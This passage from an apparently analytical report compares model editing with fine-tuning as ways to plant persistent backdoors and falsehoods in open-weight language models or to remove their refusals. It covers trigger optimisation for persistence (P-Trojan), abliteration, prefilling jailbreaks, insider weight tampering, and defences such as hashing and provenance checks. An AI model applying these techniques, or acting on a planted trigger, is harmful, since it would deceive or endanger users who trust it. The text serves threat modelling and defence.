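Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) make the fullest direct comparison in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They planted backdoors in three small models with BadEdit and with several kinds of poisoned fine-tuning, then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews. The table shows attack success before and after the clean fine-tuning.

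| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | 69 → 48 | 53 → 54 | 49 → 53 |
| Fine-tuning, rare-word trigger | 100 → 70 | 46 → 0 | 87 → 4 |
| Fine-tuning, trigger chosen to work well at first | 100 → 91 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 77 |
| Fine-tuning, trigger chosen to last (P-Trojan) | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Cui and colleagues report up to 100% persistence for BadEdit, measured as its success rate after later training divided by its success rate before. But the edited backdoors barely worked to begin with. BadEdit's target was the negative label, one of only two, so a model with no backdoor might score around 50% if the test included reviews that were already negative. The fine-tuned backdoors had to produce a specific refusal sentence, which a clean model would almost never do. BadEdit's scores may therefore have stayed steady only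 because its backdoors had little effect for later training to remove.

P-Trojan lasts because the attacker searches for a trigger that makes clean training help the backdoor. Let G_c be the gradient of the error on clean examples and G_b the gradient of the error on triggered ones. A small training step of size η on clean data changes the backdoor's error by about

−η G_b · G_c

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the clean step strengthens the backdoor. Cui and colleagues raised the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, from 0.20 to 0.60. They measured it on the final layer's token vectors instead of all the weights, so the formula only roughly explains why the method works.

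P-Trojan also survived a second round of training on programming and mathematics, with at least 99% success. That round included some of the old film reviews, and when Cui and colleagues left them out, success on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to 67%. After the full procedure, the same model scored 41% on the mathematics test, compared with 59% for a clean model given the same training, so a recipient might notice a problem.

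Fine-tuning currently looks like the better choice for a distributor who wants a lasting backdoor. The distributor can optimise the trigger for persistence, and trained backdoors have survived clean fine-tuning in working agents as well as in classifiers. BadEdit's results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J show that edited backdoors can last too, but the evidence on newer models is poor. Which technique makes a single planted falsehood last longer is an open question, because nobody seems to have put the same false fact into a current model by both editing and competent fine-tuning, and then given both versions the same later training or quantization.

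## How threat models for open-weight AI count editing

How much attention a threat model should give to editing depends on what the analyst compares it with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, based on threat modelling in computer security, for assessing whether open models make a given kind of misuse worse than it already was. The method also allows other baselines, even hypothetical ones, so it can help show what editing adds when attackers can already fine-tune.

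### The marginal-risk framework

The method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the new technology.
3. Describe the defences that exist without it.
4. Look for evidence that the technology adds to that risk.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues work through the steps for sexual images of real people, altered without their consent. The attackers are mostly individuals and online groups. They could already use Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 such images with older techniques. Platforms could take the images down, with a non-profit helping to coordinate removals. Open models still added to the risk, because people could fine-tune them to depict a specific person and then share the fine-tuned models with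 non-experts. Nobody can withdraw the underlying models, some of which run on a phone, but authorities can act against the distribution of versions made for this purpose. Their main assumption is that people will keep using models already released, whatever safeguards later ones have.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to automated searches for software vulnerabilities and reached a different result. In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too. Open-weight models have since become much better at offensive cyber tasks.

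They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the framework and found six of them incomplete. Those six were not enough to show that open models had increased the risk, though that does not make them wrong. PoisonGPT could be called incomplete for the same reason, because it describes a threat and tests one existing defence but never compares editing with another way of planting the falsehood.

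### The framework applied to editing

The framework covers one kind of misuse at a time, and the two kinds of attacker need separate assessments.

| Step | Removing refusals for one's own use | Hiding a falsehood or backdoor in a republished model |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A misusing user, often with little money or skill | A malicious distributor who needs others to trust the model |
| Existing risk | High, since fine-tuning is cheap and uncensored copies are easy to download | Substantial, since fine-tuning can plant backdoors with about 100 poisoned examples |
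| Existing defences | Safety training, which hardly slows anyone who has the weights | File hashes, benchmarks and scanners for trained backdoors |
| Evidence of added risk | A free editing tool increased the supply of uncensored models, but there is little evidence of more harm | Editing may be more precise for a single fact and may escape some scanners |
| Ease of defence | Poor against both techniques | Better with a reference model than without one |
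| Main uncertainty | Whether convenience brings in new misusers | Whether careful fine-tuning would be as precise and as hard to detect |

The result in the fourth row depends heavily on the second row. An analyst who leaves fine-tuning out of the existing risk will count all the harm an edited model could do as added by editing.

Youssef and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of training and editing. The researchers first trained models to be more persuasive and then used ROME to plant falsehoods in them. When these models talked to unmodified ones, the falsehoods spread, and did so more successfully as the conversations went on. To find out what editing added, the researchers would have had to include the same falsehoods in the training.

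Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step also covers how a new technology helps defenders, and editing might help them. Casper and colleagues discuss proposals to plant incorrect beliefs about hazardous procedures in a model before release, by editing or fine-tuning, so that someone who later removed the model's refusals would get wrong instructions. So far, it has been hard with either technique to make such beliefs carry over to related questions without side effects. A malicious distributor faces the same problems.

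### Where taxonomies and risk documents place editing

Few documents on AI risk treat malicious editing as a category of its own. Casper and colleagues come closest among those on open-weight models. They list model editing, fine-tuning, steering (changing a model's internal vectors while it runs) and pruning as forms of tampering that a full risk assessment should cover. They add that research has concentrated on fine-tuning and that many assessments leave out tampering. As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

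Li and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, sort attackers by access. Some can only poison the training data, some publish a harmful adapter, and some upload data to a company's fine-tuning service. Others can read and change the model's parameters directly, and weight editing falls under this kind of access. Sorting by access is sensible for a threat model, but it gives no reason to separate editing from fine-tuning, since anyone with direct access to the parameters could do either. Classifying attacks by the traces they leave would separate the two and be more useful to somebody designing a scanner.

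Broader definitions of tampering include editing without treating it as a separate category. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) defines tampering attacks as adversarial changes to a model's weights or to its latent activations, the internal vectors it computes while running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also discusses tampering in general, but its advice on open-weight models is about fine-tuning. It calls for models that resist "harmful forms of fine-tuning" and for worst-case assessments under malicious fine-tuning.

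The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups misuse by type of harm, such as cyberattacks or manipulation, and has a separate section on managing open-weight models. Neither editing nor fine-tuning has a heading in that scheme. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, by contrast, includes an editing attack, PoisonGPT, as a case study.

Youssef and colleagues read Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act as recognising the risk of targeted malicious alteration and requiring measures to prevent it. They say California's AI Transparency Act and China's interim rules on generative AI instead focus on the training process and its data, if they address risks at all. On their reading, the European provision would apply as much to a maliciously fine-tuned model as to an edited one.

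| Document | How it treats editing |
|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Names it as one form of tampering |
| Li and colleagues | Name it under direct access to parameters |
| *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* | Covers it within a general definition of tampering |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Speaks of tampering but concentrates on fine-tuning |
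| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Gives it no heading, since it sorts misuse by harm |
| MITRE ATLAS | Includes one editing attack as a case study |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Covers it as malicious alteration, as Youssef and colleagues read it |

Grouping editing with fine-tuning does little harm in a law or a list of risks, because a rule against malicious alteration can apply to both. It causes more trouble in testing, because if a developer calls a model tamper-resistant after testing it only against fine-tuning, readers may wrongly assume that it also resists editing.

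### What tamper-resistance research tests

TamperBench, a test suite by Hossain and colleagues, defines tampering to include any modification of weights or internal representations, but eight of its nine attacks are forms of fine-tuning. They include training on harmless data, training on harmful data with or without LoRA, and several kinds of jailbreak-tuning. The ninth perturbs the model's internal vectors. None of the nine uses locate-then-edit methods or abliteration, although Hossain and colleagues discuss abliteration as an accessible form of tampering.

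They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complies. For each attack on each model, they searched for the most harmful settings that lowered the score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. This excluded attacks that made a model compliant but too damaged to be useful. Each of the 21 models still scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

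Adding ROME to the suite would not be enough to test the threat from a distributor, because TamperBench measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. A model that gives the wrong answer when asked who landed on the moon could still get a perfect safety score. The suite's backdoor method does not test concealment either. Hossain and colleagues ran it with entirely harmful data, because someone who holds the weights has no need to hide the training data from a company's filters. That is a reasonable way to study users who misuse a model, but it provides little evidence about a distributor who must make the model look normal.

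Defences against fine-tuning are also weaker than their developers' tests suggest. Casper and colleagues note that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial training examples or steps, but outside testers usually find that the best defences last only several hundred steps. The small LoRA run costed earlier, with 1,000 examples and three passes, would take 375 steps at eight examples per step. A defence that lasts several hundred steps might therefore delay such an attacker by a few minutes.

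*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal anyway. The study tested three open-weight models:

- Qwen3.5-9B
- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining
- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, a type of defence meant to ruin the model if somebody trains it for harm

The researchers attacked models with safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, without doing any training themselves. One family of attacks combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer so that it continues from there instead of refusing. The other removed the direction associated with refusal from the model's internal vectors. The safeguards remained brittle, and the share of harmful answers rose substantially.

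*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports a similar test in which attacks on defended models succeeded less than 10% of the time. After the researchers used abliteration or prefilling, neither of which needed gradients, the success rate rose to between 16% and 97%.

Both studies support testing defences against more than fine-tuning. Abliteration is editing in the broad sense, and these defences evidently did not stop it. Such tests could also show whether a future defence that stopped fine-tuning would stop editing too.

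But the same results weaken the case that editing is a distinct threat to safeguards. A user who wants to misuse the model can write the opening of its answer without changing the weights, which takes less effort than editing or fine-tuning. An edit adds little for him unless it works more reliably or saves him from doing this for every answer. This argument doesn't apply to a malicious distributor who only publishes weights, because he cannot write the recipient's prompts.

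### Attackers with brief access

Editing could matter more to an insider, or to an intruder who gets into a company's model storage. Zeng and colleagues designed Lazarus partly for this attacker. They assume the attacker can change the weights before the model is deployed but has no control over the system prompt or the surrounding software. The attack does not need the computing resources of full training or fine-tuning.

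What he can do depends on exactly what access he has:

| Access | Editing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Can replace the stored copy of a public model | Can prepare the change in advance | Can prepare the change in advance |
| Can copy secret weights and return later | Can make the change elsewhere | Can make the change elsewhere |
| Can run a secret model for an hour, with training software available | Feasible | A small LoRA run is feasible if nobody notices it |
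| Can run a secret model, but not compute gradients | Feasible with some methods | Not feasible |
| Can read and overwrite secret weights, but not run or copy them | Shown only on small models | Not feasible |

Editing has no advantage in the first two rows. In the third, ROME needs gradients just as a small LoRA run does, so editing helps mainly if the employer monitors training jobs more closely than other uses of the model.

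Editing has an advantage in the last two rows. One version of Lazarus finds its weight changes by solving linear equations, using only forward passes, so it would suit an intruder on a server set up for inference rather than training. An attacker who cannot run the model at all would need something like GPT-6 Astra's weight-space edits, which nobody has yet shown to work on the much larger models that companies keep private.

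A private model is often a fine-tuned version of a public one, so an attacker may be able to compute a change on the public model beforehand and add it to the private weights during brief access. Adding a change after the company's training is similar to planting it before that training, so the persistence results are a rough guide to whether this would work. They suggest that some changes would survive and others would not. The change would also be small enough to transfer easily. At two bytes per number, a rank-one edit to one Llama-3.1-8B down-projection takes about 37 kilobytes and a rank-16 LoRA of the same matrix takes about 590, so this route helps an attacker who fine-tunes almost as much as one who edits.

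Most cases where editing has a clear advantage therefore involve weights that are not public. A threat model for open-weight AI could reasonably leave these cases out, but a company's plan for protecting its own weights should include them.

### Confirmed cases and demonstrations

Most of the real cases of harmful modified models that Casper and colleagues describe involve fine-tuning. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have also found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

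Casper and colleagues also mention thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. But one of the Hugging Face searches they link to is for "abliterated" models, which are made by editing, so records that describe every altered model as fine-tuned will undercount editing. Openly edited models are common, and their users know the models have been edited.

PoisonGPT and Lazarus are demonstrations by researchers. Real attackers hid a malicious program in a Hugging Face model file, but the program did not alter what the model had learned. None of these is a confirmed case of somebody covertly editing a model to harm people who trusted it. Such a case might go unrecorded, because victims may mistake a planted falsehood for an ordinary error.

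### Editing compared with other risks of open weights

On this evidence, the removal of safeguards deserves the most attention because it is already widespread and developers cannot recall released models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes guardrails as "probably removable for all open-weight models" and warns that releasing a dangerous model could be catastrophically irreversible. It also cites a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity while the guardrails were still in place, so removal is only part of the problem.

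Malicious code, poisoned training data and capability training are harder to rank. Malicious code in model files has the strongest record of real attacks and can give an attacker control of a computer immediately, though security teams have long experience looking for it. Poisoned training data can reach developers who would never download an unofficial model, and the attacker needs no access to the weights. Training a model to be better at biology or cyberattacks could do the greatest damage, but it requires more skill and money, and OpenAI's worst-case study found only modest gains on gpt-oss.

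Covert editing probably ranks below all of these for now. It needs victims who trust an unofficial or compromised copy, and fine-tuning can achieve much of the same result. The ranking could change as more people run AI agents on their own machines. Zeng and colleagues point out that these agents often use a quantized, fine-tuned or merged copy from a public hub, and have access to the user's files and passwords. A command planted in the weights could therefore do much the same damage as malicious code in a model file, but an ordinary malware scan would miss it because the file would contain only numbers. The scan would also miss a backdoor added by fine-tuning, so the growth of agents makes all tampered weights more dangerous, not just edited ones.

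### Defences for both threats

The simplest defences do not depend on how somebody changed the weights. A company can record a hash of its model when training ends, keep the hash where people with access to the model cannot change it, and check the stored model against it before each use. This would detect an intruder's edit or LoRA. It would not detect changes an insider made before the company recorded the hash, so access to the weights during development needs its own controls.

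Limiting what an agent may do also helps regardless of the technique used to alter the model. Zeng and colleagues advise users to keep credentials and important systems out of an agent's reach, log its commands and require approval for consequential ones. These measures limit the damage even when every inspection has failed, because a planted command can do no more than the agent's permissions allow. They would not help a student whose AI history tutor gives a false answer, because the tutor needs no permissions to do so.

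Provenance checks need more care. Casper and colleagues discuss three kinds of tool, and each answers a different question:

- Watermarks identify a model, for example by a pattern of small changes spread through its weights. A one-matrix edit might leave most of that pattern intact, so a watermark could correctly identify the model's origin without revealing the change.
- Heritage inference works out from the weights which model another one came from. It could help an inspector find a reference model when the distributor has not named one, whichever technique he used.
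- Proof of training verifies that a model went through a training process with specific properties. It could expose an edit that somebody made after the declared training.

Proof of training is weaker against a fine-tuned backdoor than against an edited one. A distributor could train an agent on 4,000 ordinary examples and 100 poisoned ones, declare the whole data set, and truthfully prove that this training produced the model. The proof helps only if somebody inspects the data and recognises the poisoned examples. A provenance system that records the training procedure but not the contents of the data would therefore protect better against editing than against fine-tuning.

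Some proposed defences apply only to editing. Youssef and colleagues suggest developing models that lose their general abilities when anyone edits them without a private key. Even if this worked, an attacker could fine-tune the model instead, unless the protection covered that too. They also suggest a voluntary badge for publishers who declare their edits, which might help honest publishers, but a malicious one could leave its edits undeclared.

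Classifiers can tell edited facts from unedited ones by examining the model's internal vectors and output probabilities as it answers. They work best on locate-then-edit methods and less well on some hypernetwork editors, especially when the test facts differ from the training examples. They work only if someone asks the model about the planted fact, so they are more useful for checking a suspicious answer than for checking a whole model for edits.

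Weight audits have the same limitation, since each existing detector suits one technique. Li and colleagues similarly found, when they compared defences, that methods designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another. To cover both threats, a hub can use one system for hashes, provenance and permissions, but it will need separate detectors for backdoors added by editing and by training.
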